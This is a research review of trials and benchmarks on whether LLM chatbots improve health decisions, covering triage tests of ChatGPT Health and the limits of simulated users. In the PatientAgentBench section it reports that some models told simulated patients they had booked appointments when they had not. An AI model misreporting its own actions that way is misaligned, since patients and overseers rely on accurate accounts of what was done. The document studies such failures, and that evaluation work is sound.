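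The students still had to judge the model's answer, and in one case many misjudged it. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students in the GPT-4o group recognized this before they consulted the model. GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins in childhood, and afterwards only 52.9% had the right answer. Two students asked about the age limit for the juvenile disease, then kept their original diagnosis. Few laypeople would know to ask about an age limit.

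A Finnish trial, *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026), found no benefit from access to a model. In the trial, 41 final-year students worked in eight teams on 18 simulated injuries. Four teams could consult GPT-4o mini but got no advice on how to use it. They mostly typed short, broad questions in Finnish and found many of the replies vague. Averaged over the scenarios, teams with the model made the right decision 83% of the time, compared with 93% for teams without it. With four teams in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

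The session leaders noticed that teams with the model talked less and that students sometimes read the screen in silence instead of discussing the case. They also gave these teams lower marks for teamwork, but they knew which teams had the model, and this difference could also be due to chance.

The German students may have succeeded because someone had shown them how to use the model, but neither trial compared instructed users with uninstructed ones. The trials also differed in many other ways, including the model, the time pressure and the difficulty of the task. Without a model, the German students were right about a third of the time, which left plenty of room to improve. In 14 of the 18 Finnish scenarios, every team in both groups got the answer right, so the model could hardly have helped.

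*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, the newest model in any of these trials, with 97 doctors, about three-quarters of them kidney specialists. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses for each of ten difficult kidney cases. One group worked alone and was right 37.2% of the time. The other group answered, saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and answered again, reaching 57.5%. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The assisted doctors therefore scored about 20 points higher than the unassisted doctors (the uplift) and about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone (the interaction gap).

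The doctors didn't write any prompts, so bad prompts can't have caused that gap. They often failed to adopt good advice. When a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right, the doctor switched to a correct diagnosis in only 85 of 178 answers (48%).

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a better model would help. The group with GPT-5 appears to have given about 270 answers, of which about 200 were wrong at first. GPT-5 was right in 178 of those, leaving about 25 that only a better model could have corrected. If doctors had adopted 48% of those corrections, as they did with GPT-5's correct suggestions, their accuracy would have risen by only about 4 points (25 × 0.48 / 270). If they had instead accepted every correct suggestion GPT-5 made, it would have risen by about 34 points (93 / 270). For these doctors, at least, most of the remaining improvement would have to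 come from accepting more of the model's correct suggestions.

Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This doesn't show how often doctors resist wrong advice, because the 69 seem to be all the right first answers in the group, including those that GPT-5 agreed with. Chanda and colleagues report that the dermatology physicians who worked with CORA followed its wrong advice about a third of the time, though 37 of the 46 still ended up more accurate overall.

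Bentegeac and colleagues also summarize three earlier trials with doctors, and the results vary widely. Goh and colleagues found that access to a model added about 2 points to doctors' scores (interval −4 to 8), although the model alone scored 16 points higher than either group. Everett and colleagues tested two ways for doctors to work through a case with an AI. Doctors scored 85% and 82% with these methods and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. The course may have contributed to the gain, but comparing doctors with and without the model can't show how much.

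These trials are imperfect evidence about laypeople, and it isn't clear which way the results are biased. Students and doctors know which findings matter and can sometimes see that a suggestion doesn't fit, so they should miss fewer of a model's correct answers. But they also know more already, which leaves the model less to add. The participants worked from written cases, and most of the trials asked for a diagnosis, whereas a layperson more often needs to decide whether to go to hospital right away.

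### Teaching laypeople to use a chatbot

One large trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested training with the public. It recruited 2,113 people from 11 Chinese provinces, who consulted a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini about their own health. A random half first had access to video lessons of 30 seconds or less on how to start a conversation, end it, manage the time and steer it towards their own concerns.

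Evaluators then read the conversations without knowing who had taken the lessons, and rated how well each person understood their own health needs. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People who took the lessons also had longer conversations, at about 1,500 words compared with 1,220. The lessons helped people aged 40 and over about twice as much as younger people. They helped rural residents less than urban ones, even though the team had designed the chatbot for places with few doctors.

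Very short lessons can therefore change how people talk to a chatbot, but the trial did not measure whether anyone then made a better decision. It also had no comparison group receiving ordinary care without the chatbot, because the researchers judged this impractical where doctors were so scarce. Part of the higher rating could be due to longer conversations, which give evaluators more evidence of what a person understands.

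### Chatbots that conduct the interview

A developer can have the chatbot ask users for the information it needs instead of teaching them what to report. The best test of this is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned US users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13,917 people completed a conversation. One chatbot behaved much like an ordinary assistant and let the user lead the conversation. Two asked the standard questions that doctors learn for taking a medical history, either from a fixed list or with some freedom to adapt. The other two chose their own questions. All five listed possible conditions.

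The researchers compared these lists with diagnoses that 1,228 participants reported having received from a healthcare provider. All four interviewing chatbots were more accurate than the ordinary one, by an average of 27.57%. The two that asked standard medical questions had the reported diagnosis among their top five conditions 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot scored about 59% if the 27.57% is a relative increase, or about 47% if it means percentage points.

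This is much stronger evidence for asking first than the few scripted conversations in which researchers added an ask-first instruction. It also suggests that a chatbot can share some of its conclusions before the interview is over, which could matter for users who leave early. One of the two chatbots that chose their own questions updated its list of possible conditions after every message, and it also did better than the ordinary chatbot.

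However, the score measures the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. Someone could receive a list with the right condition in fourth place, pick the first, and stay at home. The study therefore shows that interviewing makes a chatbot more likely to mention the right condition, but it can't show whether users became more likely to accept it.

The sample may also favour the chatbots. Only about 9% of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some already had it when they described their symptoms. About 40,000 people had enrolled, so roughly two-thirds never completed a conversation. If the long interviews put off people with vague or mild complaints, the chatbots that interviewed people would have been left with easier cases.

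An interviewing chatbot also depends on users noticing its questions. In one of the smaller studies by Sayres and colleagues, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions, which came in the middle or at the end of long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. In an earlier version, the chatbot asked its questions before giving an answer, and all ten participants responded.

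The team therefore moved the current best answer to a separate column and left only the questions in the conversation. In the final comparison, 130 people tried both this design and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own health questions. The new chatbot asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Conversations about symptoms grew from 3.3 turns to 5.0. Participants found the new chatbot more helpful but showed no clear preference for which to use next time. Because the layout and the chatbot's behaviour changed together, the study can't show which made people answer.

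### A questionnaire or a conversation

Symptom checkers such as Ada, which helped people in the Berlin trial, were asking users a series of questions with fixed answers long before LLMs existed. An LLM can be added to such a system so that people describe their symptoms in their own words, while the older program still chooses the questions and works out the advice.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on a public website run by Infermedica, which makes both and employs the researchers. Both versions used the same program to calculate which conditions were likely. The data cover 116,890 interviews completed between January and August 2025.

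| | Questionnaire | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the interview after starting it | 73% | 54% |
| Median time | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Symptoms and risk factors collected (median) | 32 | 36 |
| Answered a survey about their plans | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Planned to follow the advice (all who answered) | 29.2% | 34.3% |
| Planned to follow advice to use self-care | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| Planned to follow advice to go to an emergency room | 10.5% | 23.7% |
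| Planned to follow advice to call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

People who used the conversational version seemed more likely to accept advice, but users chose the version themselves, and those who preferred to chat may already have been more willing to listen. Fewer than 6% of questionnaire users answered the survey, so a 5-point difference in users' plans could easily reflect who answered. The very low figures for ambulances are also hard to interpret, because someone who takes advice to call an ambulance seriously probably doesn't stay to fill in a survey.

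People reported a recent stressful situation in 13.3% of conversations and 1% of questionnaires. Marecka and colleagues attribute this mainly to one open question about recent changes in the user's life, which was only in the conversational version. A questionnaire could include the same question, so this advantage may have little to do with the LLM.

Letting people write freely also creates a new source of error, because the LLM has to turn each message into standard medical terms before the older program can use it. In an internal check of 2,500 messages, its precision was 73%. The conversational version still performed about as well as the questionnaire on 120 written cases, perhaps because later questions made up for some of the mistakes.

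### Interviews before a doctor's visit

A chatbot can also pass a patient's answers to a doctor, so that the patient doesn't have to act on the chatbot's advice alone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist. A control group had no interview, and their doctors received only the patient's age and sex.

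Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average after a chatbot interview and 4.41 minutes without one. Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading the fuller reports, so they saved a little over a minute per patient. Patients who had been interviewed rated the ease of communicating with the doctor 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who had not. A third group had staff to help them use the chatbot but did no better than patients who used it alone, so users may need little training when the chatbot leads the interview.

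It is less clear whether patients received better care. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses or treatment plans between the notes doctors wrote with the chatbot's report and those they wrote without it. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it also gives no sign that the report changed their decisions. The trial is good evidence that the interview saved doctors time and improved communication, at least compared with a report that contained almost nothing.

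Google tested a newer model in a similar role. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent appointment. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible conditions included the diagnosis in the patient's records eight weeks later. Independent clinicians rated AMIE's lists about as highly as the doctors' but found the doctors' plans for what to do next more practical and cost-effective.

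The study had no comparison group, and the doctors had read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, which could have increased agreement between the two. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The physician also corrected any errors with the patient afterwards, a safeguard that people using a chatbot at home don't have.

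### When people have benefited

Accuracy improved most when the model received the whole case, the task was hard for people without help, and users knew enough to question a suggestion. When patients had to supply the facts themselves, chatbots did better if they interviewed them. Passing the results to a doctor saved time and left the decision to someone qualified. A stronger model alone is a less reliable way to close the gap. Newer ChatGPT versions haven't steadily improved at choosing a level of care, and doctors used only half of GPT-5's useful corrections.

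The finding about interviews is the firmest, because Breda and colleagues randomly assigned a large number of people with real symptoms. However, they assessed the model's answers, not people's decisions. The rest of the pattern comes from comparing trials that differ in their users, models and tasks all at once, and several of those trials had only a few cases. A current chatbot that interviews its users well will probably have a smaller interaction gap than the Oxford researchers found. No one has measured how much smaller, or whether its users would choose the right care more often than people with a search engine.

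## Can tests without real people stand in for them?

Trials with real users are slow. The Oxford trial was published about 16 months after the researchers collected the last answers. Tests without people cost less and can cover a new product within days of its launch. To try to bring such tests closer to real use, researchers write cases as messages from a patient or have the model talk to a simulated user, which is another model instructed to play the person asking for help.

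### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. According to their log, it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 60 vignettes covering 30 cases. One version of each case gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added data such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers sent each vignette to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor in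 the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now.

Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. On the other half, which had one correct level each, ChatGPT Health did well with moderately urgent problems and badly with the least and most urgent ones. It was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient should see one within 48 hours, but only 35% when the patient could stay at home and 48% in emergencies. In the other 52% of emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough, typically seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

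Remarks from friends or family playing down the symptoms made the advice less consistent, but didn't reliably make it less urgent. They had no significant effect on under-triage where only one answer was correct. Where two were acceptable, they raised the share of answers that shifted to a different urgency level from 3.3% to 13.3%. That is a fourfold rise, although the paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7. Of the 40 shifts across messages with and without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. At most eight of those 19 came from messages without a remark, so at least 11 answers became more urgent even though someone had played the symptoms down.

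The researchers also used seven cases of suicidal thoughts to test when ChatGPT Health would display its crisis support message. The message appeared in only 41 of 224 answers, with no clear relation to how much danger the patient was in. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared all 16 times when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, but never when the same vignette also included laboratory results and vital signs.

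### The cases behind the emergency figure

The 52% figure comes from 64 answers to only four vignettes about two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had brought only partial relief. ChatGPT Health's explanations often described the patient's continued ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

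After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four with textbook symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these answers would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 / 192). Both rates depend on which cases the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants hardly changed most answers, so the study tested less than 960 independent answers would have.

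The test's format may also have affected the result. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Australia tested how much these instructions mattered.

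Their first experiment used 17 new cases, including one of asthma. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to answer by choosing a letter, they recommended emergency care for the asthma patient in 0% to 24% of runs. When they could reply in their own words, they recommended it in every run. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper, based only on this experiment, concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

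The October 2026 version withdraws that general claim because a second experiment with the original 60 vignettes gave a different result. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered the original and rewritten vignettes, with a letter or in free text.

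| Wording and answer format (models from 2026) | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The format closest to ordinary use, a patient's wording with a free-text reply, had the lowest accuracy and an emergency under-triage rate close to the one Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported. Asking for a multiple-choice letter in response to the same message cut that rate by more than half.

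The replies to the patient with ketoacidosis who reported only symptoms help explain why. When answering with a letter, all six models chose the emergency department every time. In free text, they said this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted each reply to one of the four letters. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. They often chose the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours", so those replies counted as under-triage.

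By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text replies made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. The physician who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 replies as safe. The physician also often disagreed with the answer key, and did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences.

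The replication doesn't show that the original failures were all due to the format. Each format produced new replies, so the models' advice may have changed along with their scores. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and their physician reviewed few replies. But the emergency figure ranged from 17% to 50% on the same four cases with the same six models, so none of these figures can serve on its own as a measure of safety.

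### Why a written test can err in either direction

A written test can make a chatbot look safer than it is because the test message contains everything the researchers consider important, in a sensible order. Half of the ChatGPT Health vignettes included findings such as blood test results. Real users leave things out, and they may ignore the important part of a reply.

The same test can make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is because the conversation stops after one reply. The chatbot gets no credit for asking a question that would have revealed the emergency, or for suggesting a sensible plan that depends on what the patient does next. A real patient might also go to hospital despite weak advice, because they feel worse or a relative insists.

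Suppose 100 people with ketoacidosis are advised to check their ketones and go to an emergency department if the reading is high. A test that classes this advice as care "within 24 to 48 hours" records 100 failures. In practice, the advice fails 20 people if 80 check and go, and 70 if only 30 do. The reply is the same in both cases, so no method of scoring its text could distinguish them.

During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that complete, orderly vignettes give a chatbot the best possible conditions, so the error rates are probably a lower bound on those in real use. They had required the chatbot to answer with a letter so that other researchers could reproduce the scoring without judging each reply, and they added to the paper that this might miss more hedged advice. They also argued that emergencies deserve a stress test even if few queries involve them, because a rare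 failure can harm many people when millions use the product.

The case for a stress test is convincing, but the lower-bound argument is weaker. The study's results support that argument for the vignettes with one correct answer taken together, where accuracy was 77.9% with objective data and 54.6% without. For emergencies, however, accuracy was lower with the data (43.8%) than without it (53.1%). ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in five of 16 answers when it had the laboratory results and in none when it had only symptoms. There were too few emergency cases to show that less information is better, but these results do show that more information doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. In their reply to a reviewer, the researchers accepted that only a direct test with more natural messages could establish the direction and size of the difference.

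Written tests give firmer results when they compare answers to messages that differ in only one respect. The ChatGPT Health study showed that adding laboratory results could stop the crisis message from appearing, and it didn't need a realistic patient to do so. Researchers couldn't control that comparison as well with people in distress, and it revealed a fault that OpenAI could fix.

### Simulated patients and simulated students

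A simulated user could solve the main problem with written tests, since it can answer a chatbot's questions. Bean and colleagues tried this by repeating the Oxford trial with simulated patients. A language model received a vignette and the trial's two questions, exchanged messages with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and then answered the questions. The researchers ran each vignette ten times with each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in total.

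The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%. The real participants reached at most 34.5% and 44.2%, respectively.

A simulation that makes the task too easy could still be useful if it showed which cases people find hard. To check, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting real participants' accuracy on each vignette from that of simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one vignette than another, real participants would tend to as well. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+, so the simulation gave no useful indication of which vignettes people found hard. For dispositions, they were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, with wide margins of error because each line was fitted to only ten vignettes.

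The slopes for dispositions are slightly more encouraging than they look. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, the simulated patients were right either every time or never. GPT-4o's slope of 0.33 therefore means that its real users were right roughly 33 percentage points more often on vignettes the simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. But real users of the same model gave different answers to the same vignette, and the simulation reproduced almost none of that variation.

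Chang and colleagues tested whether a simulator could learn from real conversations. GPT-4o simulated a ChatBench participant by writing an opening message to the chatbot, then either continuing the conversation or submitting an answer. They trained one version on people's conversations about 237 of the questions, tested it on the other 159, and measured how closely its accuracy on each question matched real users' accuracy.

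| Method of predicting users' accuracy on new questions | Correlation, GPT-4o users | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b users |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results worse than giving the question directly to the model did. It rarely made the mistakes that people make, so it answered too many questions correctly on every attempt. Training improved the predictions considerably, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the model alone. Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation between questions unexplained, though part of that is noise.

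The training conversations also involved the same two chatbots as the test. Developers would most want a simulator to predict how people will do with a new model, but the experiment doesn't show that it can. For example, people may write different messages to a chatbot that asks more questions, and a simulator's training data wouldn't include those messages if it came from older conversations.

### Too cooperative, too informed and too uniform

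The most detailed comparison of simulated and real users concerns customer service rather than health. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent to do things such as change a flight booking or return a purchase. It compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of the customer across 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

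The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". It scored lower with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour, probably because those models had trouble following the task instructions.

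The simulated customers were too cooperative. A real customer might call a fee ridiculous and demand that the agent waive it, while a simulated one would politely suggest trying another email address. The simulated customers also gave too much information too early, which left the agent with less to find out. One might open with a full name, email address, order number and order date instead of just asking for help with a return.

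Their style was also too uniform. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained polite language, compared with 15.3%. Zhou and colleagues scored the similarity of each such feature as

Similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (sum of the two rates)

For politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The overall index averages scores for behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT models, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

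Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough. An impatient simulated customer, for example, may be no more realistic than a patient one if it still knows exactly what to ask for. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate with the simulator predicted its success with people less well than before.

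Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on the tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, but with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded three times out of five.

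Chance may explain part of the first difference. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so some of the "0%" tasks were probably not impossible even with simulated customers. Chance can't easily explain the second difference. The agent's average success with simulated customers across all shopping tasks was about 68%, so repeating the medium tasks would more likely have raised their simulated score than lowered it. But each difficulty level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

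GPT-4o's success rate as the agent also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two reports used different simulators, someone comparing their agents could mistake the effect of the simulators for a difference between the agents.

A single simulated user also hides differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points. The simulation was also less accurate for the Black participants, with an average error of 20.3 points across difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 for the White participants. A developer who tested only with simulated customers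 would have missed both the agent's lower success rate for Black participants and the simulation's larger error for them.

### When simulated users disagree

People who use a chatbot for advice often start with an opinion, so a realistic simulator should respond as they do when the chatbot agrees or disagrees. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected 1,777 in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. GPT-6 Luna then wrote its own version of the user's next message. Another model judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back, meaning that they doubted, disputed or rejected the assistant's reply, or insisted on the user's own position.

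Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Splitting the conversations by whether the assistant's position was correct, again as judged by a model, helps explain the difference.

| Assistant's reply | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user, judged correct | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed with the user, judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
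| Agreed with the user, judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| Agreed with the user, judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

Real users mostly reacted to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

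The last row of the table matters most for medical and legal advice. Suppose someone believes that a dangerous headache is due to stress, and the chatbot wrongly agrees. A real person will usually accept this, and the conversation ends with the mistake uncorrected. A simulator like Luna will often object, which gives the chatbot a second chance to get it right. Simulated conversations could therefore make a chatbot seem much better at recovering from its mistakes than it is in practice.

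Like people, other simulators pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 43.4% and 23.6% of the time, respectively, about twice as often as people in both situations. Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs but didn't make it respond to disagreement. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown worked better, but mainly because Luna corrected its own position less often. It still disputed about half of the challenges judged incorrect, almost as many as before.

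Huang used models to label pushback and correctness, and no person checked the labels under the study's own definitions. Some of Luna's other replies, such as claims that the assistant had misunderstood the request, were also disguised disagreement, and counting them would shrink the difference between Luna and real users. The main comparison also leaves out people who stopped replying, which simulators rarely do. The size of the difference is therefore uncertain. Results for one simulator also don't carry over to another.

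### What simulated users can test

Simulation is still useful for work that doesn't require closely imitating people. Developers can repeat the same conversations after every update to check for new faults. They can test emergencies and suicidal crises without putting anyone at risk, and try many versions of a chatbot before choosing a few to test with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend dividing the work this way and using a smaller set of human conversations to check whether the simulated ranking of the chatbots holds.

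A failure with a cooperative, well-informed simulated user is often more informative than a success. If a chatbot misses an emergency when the patient answers every question clearly, it will probably miss it when the patient is vague. Real users may still do better, since people in the shopping study sometimes succeeded where simulated customers never had. But developers can read the failed conversation to see whether the chatbot or the simulator caused the problem, while they have little reason to examine a successful one.

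*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) shows how much a test with simulated patients can find. It tests ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios, in which a simulated patient asks a health assistant for advice or practical help, such as booking an appointment or refilling a prescription. The assistant can see the patient's medical record and use 15 software tools, but it has to ask questions to find out what is wrong. Two of the ten models also score every conversation, including the assistant's use of the tools, from 1 to 5 in six areas.

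Almost every model completed the patient's request, but many didn't check whether something more urgent was wrong. The share of conversations scored at least adequate on triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on clinical safety in 94% of conversations but on triage in only 36%. The weakest models sometimes told patients that they had booked an appointment when they hadn't. Researchers can confirm this failure from the record of tool use, even if the simulated patient is unrealistic, but a multiple-choice exam could not reveal it.

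The scores depend partly on which patients the researchers chose to simulate. They made 53% of the patients cooperative and the rest anxious, terse, stoic, sceptical or confused. Triage scores were generally lowest with the terse, stoic and sceptical patients, who gave less information or resisted advice. GPT-5.5's average varied by 0.79 points between personalities, more than the 0.46 points separating it from Gemini 3 Flash overall. Nobody knows how common each type is among people who would use such an assistant, so a pass rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of real patients would receive adequate triage.

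Clinicians rated a sample of the conversations 4.78 out of 5 for realism. This suggests that the simulated patients sound real, but it doesn't show that they leave out the same facts as real patients or accept the same mistakes. The clinicians' scores for the assistants were usually within one point of the automatic scores, which were stricter on safety and triage. But the two models that produced the automatic scores, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also ranked first and second. The researchers hid the assistants' names, but a model may still favour replies that resemble its own.

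Developers can therefore use PatientAgentBench to find and fix faults in an assistant, and to compare assistants under the same artificial conditions. It can't measure assisted accuracy or uplift, because it scores the assistant's conduct and no real patient makes a decision. An assistant could pass in all six areas by clearly advising someone to go to hospital that evening, but the test wouldn't show how many people would go.

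## How should a test with real users be designed?

A health service can use benchmarks and simulated patients to find faults in a chatbot it wants to offer the public for choosing a level of care. To learn whether people make better choices with the chatbot than without it, the service needs a trial with real people.

Researchers were already designing such tests when ChatGPT appeared. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) pointed out that most benchmarks have an outsider judge the quality of a model's final output. Under their framework, a test can measure the final output or the process that led to it, take an outsider's view or the user's, and assess quality or what users enjoy or prefer. These three choices give eight kinds of measurement, of which an ordinary benchmark covers one.

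They tried the framework on five tasks with four models older than ChatGPT. In one task, 342 people each answered half of their MMLU questions with a model's help and half without. TextBabbage, a small version of GPT-3, was the least accurate model working alone, but its users did best on the nutrition questions. There were only six nutrition questions, and such reversals were uncommon, so this is weak evidence against choosing models by benchmark. The crossword task was clearer evidence against relying on users' opinions. People rated TextDavinci, another version of GPT-3, the most helpful model, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles.

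Lee and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system, which includes the interface and the software that turns a user's text into a prompt. A different layout or hidden instruction could change the result, so the health service should test the chatbot in the form the public will use.

### The claim, the users and the comparison

The claim "the chatbot helps people" is too vague to test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying the users, the access they get, the outcome that should change, the comparison and the period. For example, the health service might claim that, in a single session, UK adults with access to its chatbot choose the right level of care for new symptoms more often than similar adults using their usual sources. A trial of that claim can't show that the chatbot helps people recover sooner or manage a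 long-term illness.

A trial measures only how well users do with AI at the time it is run. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. One said that people often confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few more years of practice.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the chatbot. Students and members of online survey panels are easy to recruit, but a health service also has patients who are old, in pain, unused to typing or not fluent in English. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing tests for assuming one "universal" user, although people differ in expertise and emotional state, and models may respond to them differently. Researchers should measure participants'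 experience with AI and knowledge of health before assigning them to groups, so that they can balance the groups on both and check later who benefited.

The trial should compare the chatbot with whatever people would use if the service didn't offer it. For many people, that is a search engine or a health website rather than their own knowledge alone. If the service already runs a symptom questionnaire or a telephone line, the comparison should be with that.

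People's usual sources now often include AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, warns that AI features in search engines can expose a control group to AI when it is supposed to have only the internet. This is a problem if the study is meant to measure the total effect of AI. If 20% of the control group got the same help as the chatbot group, a true uplift of 7 percentage points would be measured as 5.6. But the health service wants to know what its chatbot adds to what people already do. People in its control group should therefore be free to use ChatGPT if they normally would, and the researchers should record how many did.

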